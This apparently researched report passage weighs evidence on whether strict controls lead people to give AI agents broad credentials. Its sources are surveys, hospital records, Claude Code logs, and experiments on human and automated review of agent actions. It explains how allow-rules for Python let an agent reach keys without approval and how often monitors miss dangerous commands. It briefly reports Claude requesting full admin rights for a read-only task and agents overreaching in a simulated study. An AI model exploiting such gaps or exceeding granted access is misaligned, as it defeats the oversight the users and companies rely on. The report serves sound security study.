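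*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports on interviews covering 27 critical-infrastructure organisations. Participants said unapproved AI use was widespread, and that it started before official tools arrived and continued afterwards, so a lack of approved tools can't fully explain it. Only one organisation reported no such use, and it credited early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. That is consistent with the case for strict enforcement, but it is a single organisation and could report only the use it had observed.

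The researchers found no evidence of unapproved agents at any of the 27. They mostly found people typing questions into chatbots, which doesn't require giving the chatbot a credential. Secret use therefore shows that employees will get around a ban on AI, but not that they will share their logins with it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about agents. It reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 more. All used agents, and most of the interviewees used Claude Code. Several approved requests without reading them properly. One said there was no way to go through them all, and another, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and test the result at the end. A third sometimes bypassed permissions from the start because clicking every ten seconds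 defeated the point of being faster.

These people loosened the agent's settings under time pressure, much as the displacement claim would predict. But many ruled out giving agents passwords, tokens and other credentials, and some who used blanket approvals still kept credentials and certain commands off-limits. In the survey, 62% of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant root access, which gives full control of a computer. By their own accounts, then, people can tire of prompts and still decide separately whether to hand over broad credentials.

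Fifty-six percent of the same respondents also asked for finer control over what agents can do or reach. One wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention. Three of the interviewees already watched less closely when the agent worked in a sandbox or another controlled environment. For these users, a tight limit on the agent's reach would relieve the burden of frequent prompts, so "strict controls" may be too broad a category for the question.

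The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and referrals, so the study has the usual weaknesses of a volunteer sample. The sample also leaves out people who gave up on agents. Developers aren't typical employees, because many know what a leaked token can do and their tools offer settings that an accounts clerk may never see.

These practitioners' agents may already have more access than the practitioners say they would grant. Salerno and colleagues note that agents currently rely on the computer's operating system permissions, which were not designed for such fine distinctions. A developer who would refuse to type a password for an agent may still run it under an account already logged in to the company's code store and cloud services. Asking about permission requests would not reveal that access, because the developer may never have seen a request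 for it.

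## What surveys report about shared passwords and agent access

Interviews can explain why people share logins but not how many do, which a survey can measure if it reaches a representative group and covers the right behaviour. The survey that comes closest to testing whether strict controls lead users to hand over broad credentials concerns hospital staff who use each other's logins, so it applies to agents only by analogy.

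### Borrowed logins in hospitals

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, surveyed Hebrew-speaking medical staff and students online during 2014. They expected people to be reluctant to admit giving away a password, so they asked respondents whether anyone had ever given them one. Of the 299 people who answered, 220 (73.6%) said yes. The 171 who gave a number reported receiving 4.75 logins on average.

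All 45 residents, who are doctors training in a specialty, had received a colleague's login, compared with 38 of the 66 nurses. The reasons people gave differed even more from group to group:

| Group | Had no account but needed the system | Everyone else | Permissions didn't cover their duties | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 83% | 33% | 69% | 24% |
| Students | 77% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
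| Nurses | 10% | 61% | 15% | 45% |

The accounts clerk could give either reason. A clerk might have no connector, like an intern with no account, or have one that can't open the right mailbox, like an intern whose account doesn't cover the work. Hassidim and colleagues attribute the missing accounts to turnover. Medical students in Israel can change departments as often as every week, and registration is strict and slow, so people start work before they have an account. The researchers attribute the missing permissions to understaffing, especially on call, when interns and students take on tasks that their accounts don't allow.

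Hospitals also limit what nurses can do, yet few nurses gave either reason. Hassidim and colleagues think this is because the rules define a nurse's job precisely. Nurses may carry out only activities on an approved list, so a hospital can match their accounts to the list. A nurse can pass anything else to a doctor, who may have nobody to pass it to. On this reading, tight permissions cause little trouble when they fit the work and someone else can take whatever falls outside them. However, the survey didn't measure how well anyone's permissions fitted their work. A simpler explanation may be that nurses change departments less often than students, so they have more time to get an account.

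Still, 58% of the nurses had received a colleague's login, and at most 25% cited either reason in the table, so most of those who received one must have had other reasons. The gap may be wider, because the 25% may refer only to nurses who had received a login, not to all nurses. Fixing the nurses' accounts and permissions would probably have left much of the sharing in place.

The 73.6% is a poor guide to medical staff in general. Hassidim and colleagues emailed the survey to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups. They estimate that about 2,500 people saw it, so only 12% answered. The true figure for those 2,500 could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the others had ever received someone else's login, to 97%, if all of them had. People with an interest in the privacy of medical records may have been more likely to reply. The question also covered a whole career, so a senior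 doctor could say yes because of a single login received as an intern, and the researchers couldn't match a person's reasons to the job they held at the time. Among respondents who marked only one job title, students, interns and residents had still received more logins than average, and nurses fewer.

Hassidim and colleagues concluded that strict rules requiring a separate login for every staff member may lead to password sharing. They also warned that smart cards and fingerprint checks could make things worse, since staff might leave their cards out for one another or go back to paper forms. Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers had no hospital with looser rules for comparison and no data on staff who used cards or fingerprints. They did find a large difference between groups working under the same national regulations, which suggests that strictness alone doesn't explain password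 sharing.

### Surveys about agents

Several companies have surveyed workers about agents, though mostly about what people do and less about why. In May and June 2026, the password-manager company 1Password surveyed 1,000 employees of US firms with at least 250 staff. Half were developers and engineers, and half worked in IT or security. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 65% of the developers said their employer expected or encouraged them to use agents, while 33% said they had a secure way to do so. At least 32% of the developers therefore said they were expected or encouraged to use agents but did not report having a secure way to do so.

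These developers seem to have lacked an approved route to access, rather than having a strict one. Some may have had an approved route so slow that they didn't count it, and the claim that strict controls push users to hand over broad credentials would then apply to them. The published figures don't separate the two situations.

Forty percent of the developers gave agents access that continued after the task was finished. This breaks the principle of least privilege, but those developers weren't necessarily working around controls or handing over broad credentials. The figure would include a read-only token for a single folder that nobody revoked, or a connector that the company itself had set up to renew automatically.

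The answers about storing keys and tokens are better evidence of motive, even though they cover credentials in general and not only those for agents. Seventy-one percent of respondents used at least one method that 1Password considers insecure, such as writing a key directly into code or sending it to a teammate in a chat message. Only 8% used insecure methods alone, while 64% combined them with secure ones. About nine in ten of the people who used insecure methods therefore also used a secure one for some of their credentials, so a company can't fix the problem just by buying everyone a vault.

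IT and security staff sent secrets through chat or email more often than developers did (27% versus 20%). They may handle more secrets, since they also used vaults more. Atwell attributes the mix of good and bad habits to security practices that are too cumbersome for people under pressure to ship code quickly. That may be right, but it is 1Password's interpretation, and the published results include no question about why people stored keys where they did.

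Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) has a more direct figure on passwords. Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, commissioned a March 2026 survey of 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. All of the workers had used AI in the previous three months. Sixteen percent said they had entered, uploaded or shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool or agent in the previous six months.

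The wording covers different acts. A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message may not notice that the message contains a password. That exposes a secret but doesn't give anything access, unlike when a clerk types a login into an agent so that it can open a mailbox. Okta's 16% includes both, so it can't be used to tell how many people gave an agent access. The figure is also slightly at odds with the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which most software practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Okta's respondents had a wider range of jobs and were reporting what they had done, which may be less cautious than what people say they would do.

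More than 20% of workers who had used AI tools without approval had shared logins or passwords, compared with 16% of all workers. Since 52% of workers had used unapproved tools, these figures imply that roughly one in ten of the others had shared logins too. Those who used unapproved tools were also more likely to have shared other information. Forty-five percent had shared HR information, compared with 36% of all workers, and 39% had shared confidential documents, compared with 29%. They may be heavier or less careful users of AI whatever their employers' rules, so their higher rate of password sharing doesn't by itself show that strict rules drove people to unapproved tools and led them to share passwords there.

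Okta also asked why people used unapproved tools. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for using an unapproved AI tool | Share |
|---|---|
| Using their own account was easier | 80% |
| Their team already used the tool and considered it normal | 78% |
| The approval process was too slow or difficult | 57% |
| The approved tools didn't meet their needs | 49% |
| They didn't know they needed approval | 6% |

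The 57% who called approval "too slow or difficult" are probably the best support for displacement in any of these company surveys, because they show that complaints about approval are common among people who go around it. But 80% said their own account was easier, so at most 20% can have complained about approval without also giving that reason. For the rest of those who complained, approval would have to be quick enough to compete with an account that already works. "Too slow or difficult" could also refer to a security review or an understaffed help desk. These are all reasons for choosing a tool, and Okta published no reasons for handing over a password.

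Dashlane, another password-manager company, surveyed 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the US, the UK and France. The central result in Dashlane's *Misplaced Trust* is that employees give agents access to their work accounts, often without the IT department's knowledge. Moore (2026), in *The risks of AI spread faster*, says workers do this to make their jobs easier. A clerk who had given up on a three-week wait could give the same reason as one who simply wanted convenience.

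Dashlane's *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026) leads with the finding that 72% of businesses had a security incident in the past year related to agents' credentials or access. Okta's survey found a lower share, 58% of executives, even though it asked a much broader question, about any security issue or close call related to AI. The use of agents grew between the two surveys, which may explain some of the difference, and the rest may come from who answered and what they counted as an incident. Neither figure shows whether the credentials came from an employee avoiding a control or from the company's own setup.

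The company's own setup may well be why some agents hold broad credentials. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), based on a survey of more than 300 security executives, reports that some organisations manage their agents through shared credentials with broad permissions. According to AInauten's *The agent security gap*, only about a third of the 107 enterprises surveyed by the news site VentureBeat gave every agent its own identity with its own scope. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside sales databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials. An employee who builds such an agent with the tools provided may give it a broad credential without bypassing any controls.

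### Surveys of unapproved AI use

Far more surveys cover unapproved AI use in general, and their results vary widely. 1Password (2025) estimated that 25% of North American office workers use unapproved AI. Later estimates are at least twice as high (Williams, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*; Loupia, 2026, *IA générative en entreprise*; Udinmwen, 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*).

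| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password, published October 2025 | North American office workers | Using unapproved AI apps at work | 25% |
| BlackFog, published January 2026 (Williams) | 2,000 employees of larger UK and US companies | Using AI tools the employer hasn't approved | 49% |
| Okta, March 2026 | 492 office workers who had recently used AI | Ever using an AI tool for work without explicit approval | 52% |
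| WatchGuard, April 2026 (Loupia) | 684 employees of small and medium-sized companies | Using AI tools management hasn't approved | 64% |
| PagerDuty, published June 2026 (Udinmwen) | Office workers | Secretly using banned AI tools | 66% |

The percentages rise with each successive survey, and some of that rise may be real. But each company asked different people a different question, so the figures are weak evidence of a trend. Reading them as a trend would also make any rule introduced in early 2026 look as if it had backfired.

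Okta found the most unapproved use in the United States, at 67% of workers, and the least in France and Germany, at 31% and 32%. 1Password found almost no difference between countries. Of the five it listed, the United States had the lowest figure, at 25%, just below France and Germany at 27%. The ranking seems to depend on whom each company asked and how, so the differences are weak evidence that European caution about data works or that American employers are driving their staff away.

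The rate of "unapproved" AI use also depends on what each employer approves. If a company withdraws its approval for half the AI tools its staff use, its rate of unapproved use will jump even if nobody changes what they do. A correlation between strict rules and unapproved use could therefore arise without any displacement. To avoid this, researchers would have to count something that means the same at every company, such as whether a person has given an agent a full login.

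One of BlackFog's questions comes closer to that. Williams reports that 51% of the 2,000 employees had connected AI tools to other work systems or apps without the IT department's approval or oversight. Such a connection normally needs a credential, which could be anything from a token for one calendar to an administrator key. Slightly more employees had made these connections than had used unapproved tools, so at least a few must have connected tools their employer had approved.

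BlackFog also found that 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option, which suggests that providing one would remove a common excuse. But 60% agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risks if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Some employees must have agreed with both statements, and an official tool that was slower than the unofficial one might not persuade them to switch.

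### Sharing where few rules exist

Strict controls can explain this behaviour only where employers have them, and many employers don't seem to have even a written policy. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), only 37% of security leaders said their organisation had a formal AI policy. In Okta's survey, 57% of office workers described their employer's AI policy as unclear, hard to find or nonexistent. CybSafe's *Oh, Behave!* reports that 43% of workers had shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge, and that 52% of employed participants had never had training on the security or privacy risks of AI.

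Most of these figures come from companies with products to sell, but the International Society of Automation, a professional society, found something similar. It surveyed Canadian office workers, and nearly half had received no guidance from their employer on using AI safely, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Nearly Half of Canadian Workers Have No Employer Guidance* (2026).

None of this rules out displacement. A company with no AI policy may still block outside software or take weeks to approve a connector, and its employees would experience that as strict. An unclear policy can also lead cautious people to use the official tool and bolder people to avoid it. But where rules are missing or unknown, habit and convenience can explain a high rate of sharing at least as easily as strict controls can.

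### The interests of the companies that publish surveys

1Password, Dashlane and Okta sell products that control access, and BlackFog sells software to stop data leaving a company, so a high rate of unsafe sharing is good advertising for all four. The displacement claim is also good advertising when it is used to argue for controls that are easier to use. Okta advises companies that a stricter policy won't solve the problem, because employees will ignore one that hinders their work. It says the secure path should be the easiest, then recommends its own products. The security strategist whom Atwell quotes makes the same argument for 1Password. Neither company published a comparison of sharing under strict and lenient policies that would support the advice.

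Okta's and 1Password's commercial interest doesn't make their numbers false. Both companies describe their samples and dates, and some of their findings are unflattering to the IT and security staff who buy their products. People also tend to under-report things they aren't supposed to do, even in anonymous surveys, which biases the numbers downward. The larger problem is the companies' choice of questions. To sell access controls, they need to know how many customers have a problem, and whether strictness caused it matters less.

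### What a survey would have to report

Suppose that a survey covers 1,000 people, half at strict employers and half at lenient ones, and that 160 of them have given an agent a broad credential. That is the same 16% as in Okta's survey, but all of the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Gave an agent a broad credential | Did not | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict employer | 120 | 380 | 24% |
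| Lenient employer | 40 | 460 | 8% |

This result would support displacement, because people at strict employers handed over broad credentials three times as often as people at lenient ones. If the 160 were instead split evenly, 80 and 80, that would suggest strictness makes no difference. If 40 were at strict employers and 120 at lenient ones, strict controls would appear to work. All three results could be published under the headline "16% of workers share logins with AI".

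None of the published figures above fills in this table. PagerDuty's 66% comes closest to the top row because it concerns banned tools, but it measures using AI, not giving it a credential, and PagerDuty reports no matching figure for lenient employers. Okta compares password sharing between two groups of workers, but it divides them by whether they used unapproved tools, not by how strict their employers were. The hospital survey has the most useful comparison, between interns and nurses, but it divides them by job.

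Surveys of the same size could supply the missing numbers. If Okta's 492 office workers were split evenly between strict and lenient employers, a gap of about seven percentage points in password sharing would be larger than chance would normally produce. With Dashlane's 3,000 workers, about three points would be enough. Either company could have looked for a large effect by adding a question or two about how employees get access for an agent and how long it takes.

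Survey answers would still need careful interpretation. Banks and hospitals tend to be strict because their data is sensitive, and their staff may differ from other companies' staff in how they work and what they will admit to. Some employers are strict because they discovered that people were sharing passwords. It would help to compare people who do similar work, and to separate strict employers that offer a usable, approved way to give agents access from those that offer none.

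Researchers would also do better to measure strictness by the company's settings and waiting times than by its employees' opinions. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives but only 43% of office workers called their organisation's AI policy very clear, so the answer depends a good deal on who is asked. People who break rules also have a motive to call them burdensome. If a survey relied on employees' descriptions, it could count some people who share logins under lenient controls as working under strict ones, and the table would show displacement that never happened.

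## What system records show about permissions and exceptions

Software logs record what people did, so they don't depend on survey respondents, who may forget or withhold things. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports log data for its coding agent from around mid-2026, when the agent still asked users to approve most actions by default. Anthropic published the figures in August to explain why it was replacing these approval prompts with automated review, so it had a reason to choose figures that made the prompts look bad.

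### Approved commands and rejected plans

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which describe the work it would do. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex, and says they examine plans more critically.

But a user may reject a plan because it is too complicated or solves the wrong problem, while even a careful reader would find little to object to in most commands. A user who read every plan and command could therefore produce the same two percentages.

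It would help to know how many of the prompts deserved a refusal. In an earlier Anthropic test, automated review blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. Anthropic treated the actions as harmless, so it counted those blocks as mistakes. If dangerous actions are that rare among customers too, a careful user would approve nearly every prompt on safety grounds, and many of the commands that users rejected must have been safe but unwanted. The comparison is rough because some of the actions in the test might never have caused a prompt. To measure inattention directly, researchers have to plant a dangerous command among harmless ones. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, and most of them approved the command.

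The approval rate rose from 93% in Anthropic's earlier figure to 97%, so the share of prompts that users reject fell from 7% to 3%. Users may be paying less attention, newer models may propose fewer commands worth refusing, or the mix of prompts may have changed. Commands covered by an allow rule trigger no prompt, and sessions in bypass mode trigger hardly any, so the 97% figure is least informative about the people who have loosened their settings most.

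### Saved permissions

Anthropic also counted the permissions that people had saved or switched on. Most of the figures are for shell commands, typed instructions that run programs on a computer. An interpreter is a program that runs code written in a language such as Python.

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every shell command | 5% |
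| Allowed every command for an interpreter | Another 43% |
| Had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started a session in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote allow rules, but very broad permissions are common either way. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote at least one that was close to unlimited. In the second, about 24% of users had such a rule.

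The 62% combines two different actions. "Don't ask again" may cover a single kind of command, such as running tests, while bypass mode covers almost everything. Someone who tried bypass mode once counts the same as someone who uses it every day.

The 25% is a share of sessions, not people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who had started 2,425 sessions in about eight months. A few people that active, with bypass mode on, could account for much of the 25%. Some of the sessions may also have run in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable.

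The share of users with an allow rule for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. A rule stays in the settings until someone removes it, so the longer people use the tool, the more likely they are to have saved one. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people were becoming less careful.

### Why permission to run Python is almost unlimited

Suppose a programmer gets tired of approving test runs and adds a rule that lets Claude Code run any command beginning with "python" without asking. A single Python command can contain a whole program, which can delete a folder, read a file of passwords, send that file to an outside server, or start any other program on the computer. Claude Code would normally ask before doing any of these directly, but under the rule it checks only how the command begins, so the agent can do them through Python without approval.

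The same applies to rules for other interpreters, such as Node and Ruby. Anthropic also includes rules that let an agent run scripts saved in a project. Such a rule can look narrow, but the agent may be able to rewrite the script before running it. Automated review suspends the broadest rules until the user switches to another mode, but Anthropic acknowledges that its list of these rules will never be complete.

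An allow rule adds no new credential, but a rule that lets the agent run Python also lets it read and use, without asking, any keys the programmer's account already holds. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed used blanket approvals but said they kept credentials off-limits. A Python rule would defeat that precaution unless something else, such as a sandbox, kept the agent away from the keys.

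### Broad permissions without a strict employer

Claude Code's records show that many people grant broad standing permission inside the official tool when the alternative is frequent prompts. They don't show that stricter controls lead users to hand over broad credentials, because they don't compare tighter controls with looser ones. The prompts were Anthropic's default, not an employer's policy, and users could turn them off unless an administrator had blocked bypass mode. Some users were probably working for themselves on their own computers, where no employer's rules applied.

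A fairer test would compare companies that disabled bypass mode with companies that left it available. If the ban pushed people towards other broad permissions, then among people doing similar work, unlimited allow rules should be more common at the companies that disabled it. The comparison would still miss developers who switched to a personal Claude account or a competitor's agent.

Nuro, a self-driving technology company in Vorwerck's customer stories, had a stricter policy. It considered it too dangerous to let engineers turn off permission checks, although the engineers hated approving prompts. One engineer, Kai Zhou, started to build an automated reviewer that approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released its own version. The ban led Zhou to look for another way to work, but his system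 kept a check on the riskiest actions. In the break-even rule, a workaround like this would therefore have a fairly low R, the expected loss outside the control.

Gusto's story sounds more like displacement. According to Anthropic, fatigue from prompts was pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. In an article published the same day, Vorwerck writes only that fatigue had slowed the team down, and describes the move to automated review as a proactive security upgrade. Neither account includes how many engineers used bypass mode before or after the move. Anthropic also chose both companies' stories to promote the feature.

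### Harm in flagged sessions

Granting broad permission matters more if the prompts it replaces were preventing harm. Anthropic studied this in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 0 meant something easily undone, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a company's live database scored 7, and leaking all of its source code scored 10.

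Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those using manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using automated review. Anthropic found a higher rate under manual approval at every severity level it tested.

Neither percentage is the risk of an ordinary session, because both leave out the sessions that nobody flagged. The gap could even appear if the two modes were equally safe, as in this invented example:

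| | Manual approval | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 50 | 50 |
| Sessions flagged, including all the harmful ones | 800 | 2,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.5% |

The safety systems could have raised more false alarms about sessions under automated review, which would make harmful sessions a smaller share of those flagged. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in each mode or the number flagged, which would be needed to rule it out.

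Users also chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who switches from automated review to checking each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes personally. A mistake in high-stakes work is more likely to reach severity 7 than a mistake in a scratch folder, so manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if users reviewed them well. But users may also give agents longer jobs under automated review, with more opportunities for harm, which would make that mode look worse than it is.

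Under "manual approval", a person may not have approved the harmful action, because an allow rule for Python, for example, would have let Claude Code proceed without asking. Automated review suspends such rules, so part of the gap may come from the rules rather than from careless approvals. It is also unclear how reliable the scores are, because Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grading against human judgement.

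The comparison is still some evidence against assuming that more prompts mean more safety. It doesn't show how much harm follows when users turn prompts off, because Anthropic gives no figure for flagged sessions in bypass mode. A company would need that figure to apply the break-even rule when deciding whether to ban bypass mode.

### Hospital exceptions that became routine

The hospitals in these records restrict which patients' files staff can open, but also provide an official way to override the restriction. The records cover hospital staff, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy.

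In Norwegian hospitals, a person's role and department have traditionally determined which files they can open. Patients often move between departments unpredictably, so staff can also open a file by recording why they need it. Staff can use a separate override in emergencies. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (2021) that hospitals allow such exceptions because blocking a legitimate user could harm a patient. Hospitals are supposed to check afterwards for abuse and to treat clear misuse as a data breach.

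In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital system that made extensive use of exceptions. They found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to be exceptional. Rostad's doctoral research found that staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used the ordinary exception 54,096 times in one month, or 17% of all the times they opened a file. They used the emergency override 67 times.

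Staff used the ordinary exception about 800 times for every use of the emergency override. Few people seem to have claimed an emergency when an ordinary reason would do. If the hospitals had offered only the emergency override, some staff might have used it for routine work or borrowed a colleague's login. But the logs can't show whether the ordinary exception reduced login sharing, because they record a doctor who borrows a login as the colleague. Finding out would take a survey of login sharing at the same hospitals before and after they introduced the exception.

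The logs also don't show that 17% of openings were necessary, because a curious employee can use the same exception as a consulting specialist. The recorded reason is supposed to help tell them apart, but a project at Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, found that about a third of the heaviest users didn't consciously choose from the list of reasons. When the project's researchers interviewed 17 frequent users, about half called the exception irritating and the other half said you get used to it. Getting used to it resembles approval fatigue, except that people stop thinking about their own requests.

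Frequent exceptions are also hard to review. Rostad and Edsberg noted that the log was huge, and a hospital can't have someone read tens of thousands of exceptions a month. In a later pilot at Oslo University Hospital, software searched about 7.3 million file openings for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and managers followed up 29. That is a manageable number, but it doesn't show how much misuse the software missed. An agent that could grant itself exceptions might produce far more of them than a doctor does, so a company would need a way to choose which to review.

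Overrides have also become routine on hospital medicine cabinets, which release drugs electronically. An override lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, describes frequent non-urgent overrides. Some nurses used them to avoid inconveniences such as queues, which fits the idea that burdensome controls produce workarounds. Other possible causes were poor training and confusion about which overrides the hospital allowed, which a hospital could address by explaining its rules better, without loosening them.

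### How administrators fix "access denied" errors

Administrators can also grant excessive access. When software wrongly refuses a legitimate user, an administrator has to find the cause and change a setting. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) reports that many insecure settings came from administrators using trial and error to get past the refusal. The study attributes much of the problem to software that gives them too little information about what went wrong.

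The study's main figure, which Shen, Shan and Zhou cite in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, is that administrators resolved 38.1% of the refusals with changes that gave too much access. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, not from system logs. Administrators who solve the problem quickly have no reason to post, whether they found the right setting or opened a folder to everyone, so the share among all refusals may be lower or higher.

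Shen and colleagues describe a real case in which a user couldn't download a video from a file server. The log contained only "Permission denied". The administrator tried several changes, some of which opened the server to more people. The cause was a setting that blocked files whose names matched a certain pattern, and the safe solution was to correct the pattern.

Messages about refused access are often vague or missing. Shen and colleagues looked for the places in the code of five widely used server programs where each program refuses access. Depending on the program, between 14.1% and 64.7% of those places recorded no message under the normal settings. Many of the other places recorded messages that left out who was refused, what they were trying to do, or which file or data they wanted.

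The researchers then built a tool that adds the missing details, and tested it with 32 administrators on six real cases. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, which also helped them find the cause in 64.2% less time on average. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports a similar result for a different diagnostic tool, which cut insecure fixes from 44% to 2% in a test with 20 participants. Both tests were small, and the researchers were evaluating their own tools, but the differences are large.

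These findings are about servers and human administrators, but the same situation could easily arise with agents. If the accounts clerk's connector fails with the message "permission denied", an administrator who can't tell which permission is missing might approve the full list, because that is sure to work. Stricter rules cause more refusals, which create more chances to make this mistake. The clerk would still be using the sanctioned route, so a company that looked only for shared passwords and personal accounts would find nothing wrong. In the break-even rule, the mistake increases r, the loss inside the control, so a stricter policy may reduce that loss by less than the company expects.

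In both tests, better information eliminated nearly all insecure fixes without any change to the access rules. This is evidence against the idea that a company must choose between strict rules and excessive grants. At least some excessive grants happen because administrators don't know what the narrower grant would be.

An agent can also grant too much access when it sets up permissions itself. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. An automated review detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. Anthropic doesn't say that Claude was trying to get around an earlier refusal, so the attempt may have had nothing to do with strict controls.

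## What experiments show about people supervising agents

For an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

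Just 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, while automated review blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

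The testers would have added almost nothing to automated review. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%. Letting either the tester or the software block a command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted on his blog that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but pointed out that automated review still missed 11% of the commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

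Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as approval fatigue would predict. But even early on, about five in six approved the command, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures. The drop may also overstate the effect of fatigue, since people who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, which would help settle this.

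The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in it could do real damage. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably check commands more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands people stop at work, although only a very large correction would bring it near 89%.

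Anthropic had the same reason to make prompts look bad here as in its usage figures. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic didn't publish the list of commands, and the "clearly dangerous" ones may be those its software recognises best. The 89% is also hard to interpret without a matching figure for harmless commands in the same sessions, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier internal test had an encouraging false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but it used different actions.

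### Rules that put off the decision

People who are tired of prompts could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 US residents from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. The agent attempted 18 scripted actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

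Thirty-four participants approved or denied every action. Another 44 had automated review, which let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first set standing rules for whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information). Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

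Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 39.6% for those with standing rules. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Standing rules also did 14.5 points worse than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

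Most of the rules that participants wrote left the decision to them. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under the "ask" rules, participants reviewed 199 cases of overreach and approved 133 of them, or 66.8%. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of the overreach. Of the 148 cases that went ahead under standing rules, only 15 did so without a person's approval.

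| Overreach action | Approved, when people decided on every action | Approved, with automated review | Approved, when an "ask" rule produced a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
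| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

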